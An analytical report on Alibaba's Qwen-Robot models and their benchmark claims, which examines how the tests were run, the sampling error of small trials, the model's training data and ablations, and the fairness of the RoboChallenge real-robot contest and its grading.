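# Qwen-Robot's benchmark results compared with rival robot foundation models

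## What Alibaba announced and how robot models are tested

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, introduced the Qwen-Robot Suite, a set of three AI models for robots, on 16 June 2026. The suite is named after Qwen, Alibaba's family of language and image models, which all three robot models draw on. Wency Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, that the suite came from the company's research unit Tongyi Lab and that selected cloud customers had already begun pilot tests.

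Engineers call models of this kind robot foundation models. A conventional industrial robot repeats movements programmed for one job, while a robot foundation model learns from recordings of many robots doing many tasks, and its makers then adapt it to new ones. This is hard because robots differ in how many arms they have, where their joints bend, and the angles their cameras look from. The body a model controls, with its arms, joints, grippers and cameras, is its embodiment. Several of the tests in this report measure how well a model retains a skill when its embodiment changes.

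Alibaba's press release, reproduced in full in Mid-East.Info's *Entering the Physical AI Era*, says the suite has "industry-leading performance across dozens of robotics benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models from different laboratories. The release names only one, RoboChallenge, a contest on physical robots in which Alibaba's object-handling model took first place on one of the two tracks. It also claims a threefold improvement over the best earlier result in transfer between robots. *Qwen-RobotManip*, Alibaba Cloud's blog post on the object-handling model, makes a stronger claim, that the model "substantially outperforms all previous models" when scenes, instructions or robots change.

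Qwen-RobotManip handles objects. It is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, meaning it turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Qwen-RobotNav steers a robot or vehicle. It uses camera images and an instruction to predict the next eight points of a path, each with a position and a heading. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Qwen robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI* (2026) lists its four jobs as following instructions, reaching goals, tracking targets and driving. A general-purpose language model can also call it as a tool. In Alibaba's example, a user wants to know whether a green umbrella is still at a coffee shop, so the language model plans the search and Qwen-RobotNav steers the robot there.

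Qwen-RobotWorld is a world model, which predicts what will happen next but does not move a robot itself. Given a picture of the present scene and an action described in words, it generates a video of the result. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) proposes using these videos as extra training data for robots, to test a robot's control software without the robot, and to guide planning.

### How a test works

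A VLA runs in a loop. It receives the current camera images and the instruction, then outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot carries them out, and the cameras supply new images for the next cycle. An attempt ends when the robot finishes the task, makes an error it can't recover from, or runs out of time.

Testers usually fine-tune a general model before testing it, which means training it further on demonstrations recorded for that test, because it has seldom been trained on the exact robot, cameras and table they use. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (Yuan, Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, typical case. The team had 130 demonstrations, recorded by people remotely steering a two-armed ARX robot. Fifty showed a bottle cap being unscrewed, and four other tasks had twenty each. The team fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip and two rival models on all 130, then ran each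 model ten times on every task and counted the successes. Rivals that testers run in this way are called baselines. Here the baselines had the same demonstrations, robot and number of attempts as Qwen-RobotManip, as a like-for-like comparison requires.

The usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task. In the bottle task, Qwen-RobotManip grasped the bottle in nine of ten attempts, got the cap off in four and put it down afterwards in three, for a success rate of 30%. A process score gives partial credit for completed steps, and each benchmark sets its own rules for awarding it. Averaging the three steps of the bottle task gives 53.3%. Yuan and colleagues label this average "Avg. success", but it is not comparable with another laboratory's success rate because it includes credit for unfinished attempts.

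Small tests also leave a lot to luck. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the testers make *n* independent attempts, the sampling error of the measured rate (its standard error, in statistics) is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The formula for sampling error uses the measured success rate because the true rate is unknown. For three successes in ten attempts, it gives √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) = 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points. The customary rough range is two sampling errors on each side of the measured 30%, which runs from 1% to 59%.

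On the same task, the main baseline, π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded once in ten attempts. The difference between 10% and 30% is a tripling, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, but chance could easily have produced it, because the difference is 20 points and its sampling error is about 17. The sampling-error formula is also unreliable at the extremes. It gives an error of zero for a model that fails every time, even though a robot with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten attempts in about one series out of eighteen.

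Halving the sampling error takes four times as many attempts, which is much easier in simulated tests, where software computes the robot, the objects and the camera images. A computer can run thousands of attempts overnight and give every model exactly the same starting scenes. EBench, a simulated benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has 794 test cases, enough to keep the sampling error of an overall success rate below two percentage points. On a physical robot, somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, and Yuan and colleagues made five or ten attempts per task in their own tests on real machines. Simulation is less realistic, because software only approximates friction, soft materials and the feel of contact. Yuan and colleagues list their heavy reliance on simulation among the limitations of their work.

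Sampling error accounts only for chance variation between attempts, not for how the results would change if the testers fine-tuned the model again, chose other objects, or tuned a baseline less carefully than their own model.

How closely the test resembles the fine-tuning data matters at least as much as the number of attempts. An in-distribution test uses scenes and tasks like those in the demonstrations. In an out-of-distribution test, the testers change the scene, the instruction or the robot. For example, in RoboTwin-Clean2Rand every model learns from simulated demonstrations with a white background, standard lighting, a fixed table height and no stray objects, and the hardest version varies all four at once. In a zero-shot test, the model has had no demonstrations for the task or robot being tested.

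Yuan and colleagues argue that in-distribution tests are a poor measure of a foundation model's value, because a model can score well by memorising patterns that recur in the test. Their evidence is fairly strong. They built a version of Qwen-RobotManip without the large-scale training on robot data, and after fine-tuning it scored 98.2% on LIBERO, a widely used in-distribution benchmark, against 99.1% for the full model. On LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to the same tasks, it scored 78.3%, against 89.0% for the full model. The argument also suits Alibaba, because its model has its widest margins on out-of-distribution tests, but the LIBERO result would be awkward for any laboratory that relied on that benchmark alone.

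Physical robots do not by themselves make a test out-of-distribution. RoboChallenge supplies demonstrations of its tasks, and Alibaba fine-tuned on them before entering.

Testing works somewhat differently for navigation models. The Qwen team reports in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) that it tested the model without fine-tuning it for any particular task. That does not make the tests zero-shot, because 5.63 million of the model's 15.6 million training samples come from R2R and RxR, two collections of indoor routes on which the team also tested it. But the test routes run through buildings held back from training. World models have no task to complete, so testers score the generated video on qualities such as smooth motion and how well it follows the instruction and physical laws. Each video benchmark has its own scale, so a 4.6 on one cannot be compared with a 0.8 on another.

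### Which benchmarks, and how many

The headline claims in the three technical reports are based on 21 named benchmarks. In the table, "generated video" marks benchmarks that score a world model's output.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Setting | Made by | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | One-armed tabletop work, 130 combinations of task and scene | Simulated | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | RobotManip |
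| LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO with seven kinds of disturbance, such as a moved camera | Simulated | Fei and colleagues, 2025 | RobotManip |
| RoboTwin | 50 two-armed tasks, in an easy and a hard mode | Simulated | Mu and colleagues, 2025 | RobotManip |
| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand | RoboTwin in altered scenes after training on plain ones | Simulated | Protocol built on Mu and colleagues' RoboTwin | RobotManip |
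| RoboTwin-IF | Obeying newly worded instructions where several actions are possible | Simulated | Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026 | RobotManip; RobotWorld in an extra analysis |
| RoboTwin-XE | Zero-shot transfer to three other robot arms | Simulated | Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026 | RobotManip |
| RoboCasa365 | Kitchen work, from single skills to long unfamiliar sequences | Simulated | Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026 | RobotManip |
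| EBench | 26 types of indoor task for a two-armed robot on a mobile base | Simulated | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026 | RobotManip |
| RoboChallenge Table30 v1 | 30 manipulation tasks on four kinds of robot | Real robots | RoboChallenge's organisers | RobotManip |
| VLN-CE R2R | Following short route directions indoors | Simulated | Krantz and colleagues, 2020 | RobotNav |
| VLN-CE RxR | Following longer, more detailed directions in several languages | Simulated | Ku and colleagues, 2020 | RobotNav |
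| HM3Dv2 object-goal navigation | Finding a named kind of object in a scanned building | Simulated | Based on building scans by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2021 | RobotNav |
| EVT-Bench | Keeping up with a moving person | Simulated | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | RobotNav |
| NAVSIM | Planning a car's path | Simulated from recorded drives | Dauner and colleagues, 2024 | RobotNav |
| HM-EQA | Exploring a building to answer a question about it | Simulated | Ren and colleagues, 2024 | RobotNav with a planner |
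| MT-EQA | The same, for questions that involve several targets | Simulated | Outside researchers | RobotNav with a planner |
| EXPRESS-Bench | The same, with attention to how the robot explored | Simulated | Jiang and colleagues, 2025 | RobotNav with a planner |
| EWMBench | Steady scenes and faithful motion in robot videos | Generated video | AgiBot, 2025 | RobotWorld |
| DreamGen Bench | Videos of three kinds of robot acting on instructions | Generated video | Nvidia, 2025 | RobotWorld |
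| WorldModelBench | Obedience to instructions and to physical laws | Generated video | Li and colleagues, 2025 | RobotWorld |
| PBench | Video quality and grasp of the physical setting | Generated video | Nvidia, 2025 | RobotWorld |

"Dozens" is loose but not far off, since it literally means at least 24 and the count is 21. Alibaba can reach 24 by counting the parts of a benchmark separately. LIBERO has four suites, LIBERO-Plus has seven kinds of disturbance and RoboTwin-IF has five suites, so splitting those three brings the total to 34. Counting each family of benchmarks once lowers the total, because four of the 21 are versions of RoboTwin and two are versions of LIBERO.

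Only one of the 21 benchmarks uses physical robots. The Qwen team designed two of them, RoboTwin-IF and RoboTwin-XE, and the threefold improvement in the press release comes from RoboTwin-XE. The results described as "industry-leading" include some below first place. The Qwen team reports that Qwen-RobotWorld came first overall on EWMBench and DreamGen Bench, but first only among open-source models on WorldModelBench and PBench.

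Alibaba Cloud also reports "500+ simulation tasks and 80+ real-world tasks" for Qwen-RobotManip alone. Yuan and colleagues tabulate real-robot results for 50 tasks, the 30 RoboChallenge tasks and 20 that the team set up on two-armed robots from AgileX and ARX.

### Weights and code

To run a model, an outsider needs its weights (the numbers set during training) and code to load them. Alibaba's publicity emphasizes the word "open-source", but applies it to the recordings of robots and human hands used to train Qwen-RobotManip, not to the model itself. Yuan and colleagues also trained the model on image-and-text data, some of which was proprietary.

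Yuan and colleagues write that they are releasing two variants of Qwen-RobotManip, one that takes the robot's recent movements into account and one that does not. The technical reports on Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav link to repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the Qwen-RobotWorld report links only to a blog post. At launch, a commenter in the forum thread *Was it expected that Qwen is working on this?* complained that nobody outside Alibaba could use the models because the company had not published weights or training scripts.

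A single forum comment is weak evidence, but the state of the repositories six weeks later is consistent with it. On 29 July 2026, Qwen's GitHub page listed both as public, last updated on 29 and 30 June, with no licence or programming language shown for either. GitHub normally detects and displays the main language of any code in a repository, so the blank suggests that the two held little besides documents. Qwen-AgentWorld, another project by the same team, had both a language label and the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. If a repository has no licence, copyright law by default gives others no permission to reuse or adapt its contents.

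Judging by that page, Alibaba had not set terms for others to use the models or released the weights a laboratory would need to rerun the simulated tests. It may have published weights elsewhere or later.

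## How Qwen-RobotManip works and which design choices raised its scores

Qwen-RobotManip joins two neural networks. Qwen3.5-4B, an existing Qwen model with about four billion parameters, processes the camera images and the written instruction, and a much smaller network turns its output into movements. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* includes ablations, experiments in which the team removed or changed one element at a time. They suggest that how the two networks were connected mattered much less than the training data and how the team represented movements as numbers.

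### From camera images to movements

Qwen3.5-4B is a transformer, a type of network that splits its input into small units called tokens and computes how each one relates to the others. Its tokens come from patches of the camera images and pieces of a text prompt. Besides the instruction, the prompt gives the robot's name, the frame rate, the side of the robot the camera is on, and the length of the task in time steps. In training, Yuan and colleagues randomly left out the name, frame rate and length 15% of the time so that the model could handle incomplete prompts. For each token, Qwen3.5-4B produces a list of 2,560 numbers.

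The smaller network is a diffusion transformer, which refines random numbers into a usable output, in this case a short sequence of movements called a chunk. It takes as input the lists from Qwen3.5-4B and the robot's current joint angles and end-effector position. Five of its ten layers use the image tokens, and the other five use the text tokens.

The training method is called flow matching. It starts with a chunk **a** from a recorded demonstration and an equally long list of random numbers **ε**, and mixes them in a proportion set by *t*, a number between 0 and 1:

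**x**ₜ = (1 − *t*) **ε** + *t* **a**

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded movement. The straight line from one to the other has the direction **a** − **ε**. The model *f* receives the mixture, the value of *t*, the robot's state **s** and the images and text **o**, and has to predict that direction. Training minimises

*L* = E ‖ *f*(**x**ₜ, *t*, **s**, **o**) − (**a** − **ε**) ‖²

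which is the squared difference between the predicted direction and the true one, averaged over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of *t*.

When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to aim at, so the software starts from random numbers and adjusts them in four steps. At each step, the model predicts a direction and the software goes a quarter of the way along it. Suppose the right movement is 5 cm and the random starting value is 1 cm. A perfect model would predict a direction of +4 each time, and the four steps would give 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm. A real model makes errors, but it makes a new prediction before each step, so later steps can correct earlier errors.

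Starting from noise also helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If some demonstrators went round an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network trained to give a single best answer may average the two routes and steer the robot into the obstacle. With flow matching, different random starts can lead to different routes.

The team deployed the model on a remote server connected to the robot by WiFi, and the server computed the next chunk while the robot was still carrying out the current one. Yuan and colleagues still list the delay and the fixed chunk length as limitations for tasks that require a robot to react in under a second.

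### One format for every robot

Recordings from different robots don't store the same quantities in the same positions. In π0, the predecessor of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, for example, the same position in the list of numbers can hold the gripper opening of a six-joint arm or a wrist joint of a seven-joint arm (Chen, Yang et al., 2025, *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy*).

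Qwen-RobotManip uses a list of 80 numbers in which every place has a fixed meaning. Each of two arms gets 29 places: seven for joint positions, nine for the position and orientation of the end-effector, one for the gripper and twelve for the joints of a robotic hand. The other 22 are reserved for additions such as the speed of a wheeled base.

The state of a single Franka arm, which has seven joints and a gripper, fills 17 of the 80 places, and the rest hold zeros. A mask, a matching list of ones and zeros, removes the empty places from the training objective. Without it, the model would be trained to predict zeros for an arm that doesn't exist. The team then averages the error over the remaining places in each example, so a two-armed robot counts no more than a one-armed one.

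Fixed places do not determine which way the axes point. Suppose two robots stand at the same table in front of a level camera, and each moves its gripper 5 cm to the right in the camera's view. Robot A's base faces away from the camera, and robot B's base is turned 90° to the left relative to robot A's. For both bases, *x* points forwards, *y* left and *z* up. For the camera, *x* points right, *y* down and *z* into the scene.

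| | Movement in base coordinates (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Movement in camera coordinates (*x*, *y*, *z*) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | (0, −5, 0) cm | (5, 0, 0) cm |
| Robot B | (−5, 0, 0) cm | (5, 0, 0) cm |

Qwen-RobotManip predicts end-effector movements in the camera's coordinate frame, and ordinary geometry converts them into the coordinates of the robot being controlled. This makes a demonstration on one robot directly useful for another. If the model used coordinates relative to each robot's base, it would have to learn different outputs for movements that look the same on camera.

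*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, puts Qwen-RobotManip in the same camera-centred group as another model, OC-VLA. The Qwen team took its version of the camera-centred approach from a paper whose first author, Anzhe Chen, is also a core contributor to Qwen-RobotManip.

The conversion depends on knowing exactly where the camera is relative to the robot, which is often poorly measured in real recordings. Chen and colleagues found that the mathematically neatest version of the format magnifies these errors. It describes each movement as if the camera were fixed to the gripper and moved with it. If the gripper turns 30° on the spot with the camera a metre away, that imaginary camera can travel 52 cm, so the format records a large displacement even though the gripper has only turned. The version in Qwen-RobotManip records the gripper's rotation and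 displacement separately, so the displacement in this example would be zero. However, this version requires all recordings to use the same point on the gripper to define its position.

If a recording has no camera measurements, a flag switches the model to movements relative to the robot's base. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a later model, CamVLA, that also predicts movements in the camera's frame but uses a second part of its network to estimate the camera's position, so nobody has to measure it.

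### The Context variant

The base model works only from the current images and the robot's current state. A variant called Qwen-RobotManip-Context also takes in a record from earlier in the same attempt, made up of camera images, joint positions and the chunk of movements that followed. Robots differ in how fast they move and how they grasp, and the prompt captures little of this. The record gives the model some evidence of how this particular robot behaves, without further training.

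To train this variant, Yuan and colleagues drew the record from a random point in the demonstration. They did this because a model that always gets the record from the moment just before can score well in training by copying its last movements. They report that models trained that way did poorly at the tasks themselves. In real use, the model gets the most recent record.

The record contains only zeros at the start of an attempt, and on real robots the Context variant tended to hesitate before moving. The team says it is releasing both variants for this reason, so users can choose between a quick start and better adaptation. But reading notes on the Fontaine blog, dated 9 August 2026, quote the project's GitHub page as saying there is "currently no plan to release the model weights". This is consistent with the repositories being nearly empty in late July.

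The Context variant scored higher than the base model on LIBERO-Plus (91.4% against 89.0%) and on the hardest setting of RoboTwin-Clean2Rand (69.4% against 62.6%), but lower on RoboCasa365 (33.8% against 35.9%) and EBench (43.6% against 45.6%). Alibaba Cloud's published highlights use the Context variant's scores for LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin-Clean2Rand and the base model's for EBench, so no single model achieved all the listed scores.

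### What the 38,100 hours contain

| Training data | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-armed robots | 3,808 | 10% |
| Two-armed robots | 6,744 | 18% |
| Mobile and humanoid robots | 868 | 2% |
| Human hands, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint | 1,933 | 5% |
| The same human video converted into robot video | 24,808 | 65% |

The robot recordings total 11,420 hours and come from nine public collections. One of these, InternData-A1, is simulated and supplies more than 3,600 hours. That leaves under 8,000 hours from physical robots, about a fifth of the whole corpus. The converted video repeats the same 1,933 hours of human activity about thirteen times with different robot arms. If that activity is counted only once, the corpus has about 13,350 hours of distinct material.

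The conversion software starts with the three-dimensional positions of the hand's joints. It places an imaginary finger between the index and middle fingertips, closer to the index finger. The midpoint between the thumb and this imaginary finger becomes the gripper's position, and the distance between them becomes the width of its opening. The direction of the wrist and the line between the thumb and the imaginary finger determine the gripper's orientation. The software then smooths the path, because hand tracking jitters from frame to frame.

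Next, one program finds the human arm in each frame and another paints over it with a plausible background. The video doesn't show where a robot arm would be mounted, so the software tries a grid of positions and keeps the one from which the arm can reach the most required gripper poses. It repeats this search for a matching pair of each of the 15 arm types. A physics simulator then calculates the joint angles and draws the robot, using depth estimates to determine where the arm passes in front of or behind objects.

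Human hands also move faster than remotely operated robots, so the team slowed the footage by a factor of about 1.7 to 4, depending on the collection.

The resulting video looks like a robot at work, but the objects in it move because a human hand moved them. Because the drawn gripper never actually holds anything, a grasp that looks right in the video might slip on a real machine. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that approximate hand-to-gripper matching and traces left by the painting limit the quality of this data.

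Xiaomi and the University of Macau avoided the conversion. Their model, described in *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026), treats the human hand as another embodiment and learns from the movement of the wrist and of the point between thumb and index finger. The paper argues that Qwen-RobotManip's format is built around robot end-effectors and does not directly capture how people grasp. It reports a score of 82.0% on LIBERO-Plus, lower than Qwen-RobotManip's. But the model learned from 6,374 hours of data and was not fine-tuned for that benchmark, so the two scores do not show whether conversion is worthwhile.

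The real robot recordings needed cleaning too. The team checked that each command came before the movement it caused, or at the same moment, which isn't the case when a recording's clocks are badly synchronised. In the part of the RoboMIND collection made with UR-type arms, the team discarded the 81% of recordings that failed. Another check calculated the end-effector's position from the joint angles and compared it with the recorded position, which showed that two collections using the same robot model could measure joint angles differently.

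Alongside the robot data, the model trained on about 28 million image-and-text examples, including questions about pictures, text-reading exercises, and descriptions of a robot's next step. The mix was nine parts robot data to one part image-and-text data. Training only on movements can weaken a language model's knowledge of words and images.

### What the ablations found

The table gives success rates on the hardest setting of RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, where all the scene changes apply at once.

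| Ingredient | Without | With | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training on robot data | 22.6% | 62.6% | +40.0 |
| Movements in the camera's frame, under end-effector control | 33.0% | 56.6% | +23.6 |
| Image-and-text data in pretraining | 54.4% | 62.6% | +8.2 |
| Detailed prompt | 54.2% | 58.3% | +4.1 |
| Converted human video | 54.7% | 58.7% | +4.0 |
| Unconverted human video | 54.7% | 55.0% | +0.3 |
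| Context, 10 refinement steps | 58.3% | 61.6% | +3.3 |
| Context, 4 refinement steps | 58.3% | 54.4% | −3.9 |

The top row compares versions from the main results. Yuan and colleagues ran the ablations in the other rows at a smaller pretraining scale, and for the prompt and context rows they used an early version of the model trained on less data. Figures are therefore comparable only within a row. For example, under joint control, a model without camera-frame movements scored 54.2% in the prompt experiment, while a model with them scored 50.2% in the data-volume experiment. The gains also cannot be added up, because the experiments started from different models.

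Training on robot data as a whole made by far the largest difference. To measure the effect of the format, the team trained models on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data in three formats. The first joined each robot's numbers end to end and padded the list with zeros. The second used the 80 fixed places but measured the end-effector's movements from its starting pose. The full format added camera coordinates.

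The team first measured how well each model predicted movements in 154 tasks that were not in the training data. With the simple padded format, more data gave erratic results for end-effector movements. With the fixed places, prediction error fell by a similar amount each time the data doubled, whether or not the model also used camera coordinates. Alibaba Cloud sums up the experiment as "alignment enables scale", and for prediction error the fixed places alone produced that effect.

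Camera coordinates mattered more once the models had to carry out tasks. After fine-tuning, with the model controlling the end-effector, the full format scored 56.6% on the hard setting, against 33.0% without camera coordinates, and 72.5% on the easy setting, against 49.0%. These gains are large, but the comparison covers only one alternative format, not every format that rivals use.

They also apply to only one way of controlling the robot. Qwen-RobotManip can output joint angles instead, as it did for its RoboChallenge entry and its best scores on the hard setting of RoboTwin-Clean2Rand. The full format also did better than the other two under joint control, so the camera's frame may have helped there indirectly by improving what the model learned in pretraining. The camera's frame is most clearly useful for transferring a skill to a different robot, because joint angles transfer poorly.

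The image-and-text data raised scores by 8.2 points on the hard setting, by 7.0 on RoboTwin-IF, which tests whether the model follows newly worded instructions, and by only 1.2 on LIBERO-Plus. The size of the 8.2-point gain is a little uncertain, because the 62.6% in that row is also the full model's main result, so it is unclear how far the team had scaled this comparison down.

Converted human video makes up two-thirds of the training hours, but its measured effect is modest. The team compared training on robot data alone with training on a 70/30 mix of robot data and human video, either raw or converted, for the same number of steps. On the hard setting, conversion accounted for nearly all of the four-point gain. On LIBERO-Plus, the score rose from 87.1% with robot data alone to 88.4% with raw video and 89.0% with converted video, so most of the gain there came from including human video,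 whether raw or converted. The largest improvement, from 72.8% to 80.0%, was on the LIBERO-Plus tasks that move the camera, which makes sense because head-worn cameras supply many viewpoints.

By the sampling-error formula, each model would need about 1,200 attempts for a four-point gap at these success rates to exceed two sampling errors. Even then, retraining with different random numbers might shift the result, and the team gives only one figure for each mixture. The experiment also held the share of human video fixed, so it does not show what the full 24,808 hours contributed to the final model.

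Changing how the two networks were connected made little difference to the scores. Three designs scored 86.4%, 87.0% and 87.5% on LIBERO-Plus, and the team chose the highest-scoring one, which also needed the least compute to run.

The Context variant's results depended heavily on the number of refinement steps. With the usual four, its movements became jittery and its average over the easy and hard settings was 63.3%, below the 65.9% of the same early model without context. With ten steps it reached 70.9%, and twenty steps added almost nothing. Yuan and colleagues credit the five-point improvement to context because, they argue, the model without it already moved smoothly in four steps. They report no ten-step run of that model, so some of the five points may come from the extra refinement.

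## RoboChallenge: thirty tasks on real robots

Nearly all the evidence for Qwen-RobotManip's design choices comes from simulation. RoboChallenge, by contrast, uses physical robots, and staff from another company set up and graded every attempt. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a fleet of ten robots of four types and a first set of 30 tasks, Table30, now called Table30 v1.

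| Robot | Build | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Two six-joint arms on a mobile platform | 11 | Pour fries onto a plate, plug in network cables, stack bowls |
| ARX5 | One six-joint arm | 11 | Open a drawer, fold a dishcloth, water a plant |
| UR5 | One six-joint arm | 6 | Stack two blocks, shelve books, feed paper into a shredder |
| Franka | One seven-joint arm | 2 | Clear clutter into a basket, press three coloured buttons in order |

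The organisers chose tasks that a person could do without practice. They supply up to 1,000 recorded demonstrations of each task, which entrants use to fine-tune their models.

### How the organisers run and grade an attempt

Entrants run their models on their own computers. During a test, the entrant's software requests camera images from the robot over the internet and sends back movement commands, which the robot carries out in order. Yakefu and colleagues chose this arrangement because getting someone else's model to run properly on unfamiliar hardware is very difficult.

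The organisers found that how testers put the objects back between attempts could swing the measured success rate between 0% and 100%, even with the same model, task and objects. They compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. Results were fairly steady when the testers had recorded the demonstrations, but erratic when they had only read the instructions. The models' own developers got the best results, because they learned where an object had to lie for the robot to succeed and kept placing it there.

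To prevent this, the organisers hold back some demonstrations from the training data and use their opening images as templates. The tester sees the template laid over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match, so every model faces largely the same starting scenes. These scenes come from the same recording sessions as the training data, which makes Table30 close to an in-distribution test, although lighting and camera positions drift over time. Entrants could also tune a model to the fixed scenes, particularly as the organisers publish videos of the attempts. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say they have not seen it happen.

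Staff score each attempt out of ten. In a drawer-opening task, the robot gets two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning the gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for returning to its starting position, which isn't required for success. Staff deduct half a point for each retry and stop the attempt after more than four failed retries in a row. A model makes ten attempts at each task, so the maximum score for a task is 100. The process score is the average over all 30 tasks.

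The two measures can differ widely. Qwen-RobotManip never completed the task of wiping a stain off a table and throwing the tissue away, but it scored 72.5 for the steps it did complete. It put three plates in a rack in all ten attempts but scored only 87.5, probably because it lost points for retries.

Alibaba entered the generalist track, where one model must do all of a given robot's tasks. A complete entry can still consist of four models, one for each type of robot. The specialist track allows a separate model for each task.

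### Who runs the contest

Dexmal, a Chinese robotics start-up, built RoboChallenge with help from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The RoboChallenge paper has 37 authors, of whom 35 work at Dexmal and two at Hugging Face. Dexmal also makes DM0, the strongest rival to Qwen-RobotManip on the generalist track.

Alibaba also has a financial interest in the organiser, Dexmal. According to Pandaily's *Dexmal Secures ~¥1B (~$140M) Across Two Rounds* (2025), Alibaba led a funding round worth hundreds of millions of yuan, which the start-up announced on 14 November 2025. The announcement came about a month after the RoboChallenge paper and seven months before Alibaba announced its win. DealStreetAsia's *China Digest* also lists Alibaba among the investors. Dexmal was therefore grading its own model against one from its investor.

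These ties don't show that anyone graded unfairly. Dexmal's own model lost, and Alibaba competed under the anonymous name "Lira_generalist", which would have made favouritism harder if the testers did not know who was behind it. Yakefu and colleagues also describe a stricter procedure in which the tester sets up the scene and software picks one of the competing models at random, without the tester knowing which. They suggested it for future competitions but did not offer it for the leaderboard.

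Outsiders can check the grading to some extent. The PRM-as-a-Judge leaderboard uses an AI model to re-score Table30 entries from the published videos. It was last updated on 20 March 2026, before Alibaba announced its result.

It is harder to check what an entrant ran, because the model stays on the entrant's computer and the organisers cannot tell whether it matches the description. Yakefu and colleagues say that an entrant on the generalist track could secretly use a separate model for each task, or have a person help steer the robot. The organisers rely on entrants' honesty and encourage them to publish their models so that others can repeat the test. Dexmal has published the versions of DM0 that it entered, according to the model's paper, *DM0* (2026). As of August, Alibaba had no plan to publish Qwen-RobotManip's weights, so outsiders could not repeat its 45% result.

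Central grading does protect against a different kind of manipulation. RoboArena, another contest on physical robots, collects results from many outside testers. In June 2026, the Chinese start-up Spirit AI announced that it had ranked first there. 连线Insight's *揭秘具身智能的榜单生意链* (2026), an article on the business of robot leaderboards, reports that people in the industry then checked 310 public test records and found that two recently registered accounts had supplied 72% of the scores. One of them reported a 97% win rate for Spirit's model over 179 tests, while Nvidia's 21 tests of the same model gave 0%. RoboArena's organisers removed the suspicious data, and the model disappeared from the main ranking. RoboChallenge does not accept results from outside testers, so its users have to trust Dexmal instead.

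### The June 2026 results

The table gives the generalist results from the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*.

| Entry | Who fine-tuned it | Success rate | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | Alibaba's Qwen team | 45% | 59.83 |
| DM0 | Dexmal | 37% | 48.43 |
| π0.5 | College volunteers | 17.67% | 31.27 |
| GR00T-MULTI | Not stated | 15.33% | 32.29 |
| π0 | College volunteers | 9% | 20.22 |

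*DM0* gives slightly different figures for Dexmal's model, 37.3% and 49.08. The difference in success rate amounts to one attempt in 300.

The comparison with DM0 is the fairest of the four, because each company prepared its own model. Physical Intelligence did not enter π0 or π0.5 itself. Yakefu and colleagues report that college volunteers fine-tuned both for the generalist track, using about 50 demonstrations of each task. The Qwen team does not say how many of the supplied demonstrations it used, but if it used all of them, it may have had up to 20 times as many per task as the volunteers.

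Results for π0.5 on the specialist track suggest that preparation made a large difference. The organisers fine-tuned that version themselves on all the demonstrations, and it succeeded in 42.67% of attempts. It picked the green boxes out of a pile in eight of ten attempts, while the volunteers' version never did. The two entries differed in the number of tasks each model had to learn, the amount of data and who did the fine-tuning. The results don't separate the effects of these differences, so the 27-point gap between Qwen-RobotManip and π0.5 is a poor measure of how much better Alibaba's underlying model is.

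Preparation also mattered in a later contest, a 48-hour final in Shanghai in which 15 teams adapted the same model to the same type of robot (智东西, *榜单之外*, 2026). One team recorded more than a hundred extra demonstrations but failed to beat its first-round score because the new recordings did not match the test tasks well.

GR00T-MULTI, which takes its name from Nvidia's GR00T family of models, is harder to interpret because the Qwen team does not say who prepared it. It ranks below π0.5 on success rate but above it on process score, and the 2.3-point difference in success rate is smaller than its sampling error of about three points.

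### Where the eight-point lead comes from

Each model made 300 attempts, ten at each of the 30 tasks. The results for individual tasks add up to 135 successes for Qwen-RobotManip and 111 for DM0, consistent with the published averages.

| Robot | Attempts per model | Qwen-RobotManip | DM0 | Difference in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | 110 | 46 (41.8%) | 21 (19.1%) | +25 |
| ARX5 | 110 | 51 (46.4%) | 50 (45.5%) | +1 |
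| UR5 | 60 | 31 (51.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | −4 |
| Franka | 20 | 7 (35.0%) | 5 (25.0%) | +2 |
| All | 300 | 135 (45.0%) | 111 (37.0%) | +24 |

The two-armed ALOHA robot accounts for the whole lead. On the three one-armed robots together, Qwen-RobotManip succeeded 89 times and DM0 90 times.

The Qwen team credits its pretraining data for the ALOHA result. This is plausible because more than four-fifths of the training hours show two-armed robots, either in direct recordings or in video converted from human footage, and the converted video includes ALOHA-type arms. But the team did not repeat the RoboChallenge test with a model trained on less two-armed data, so the explanation is untested.

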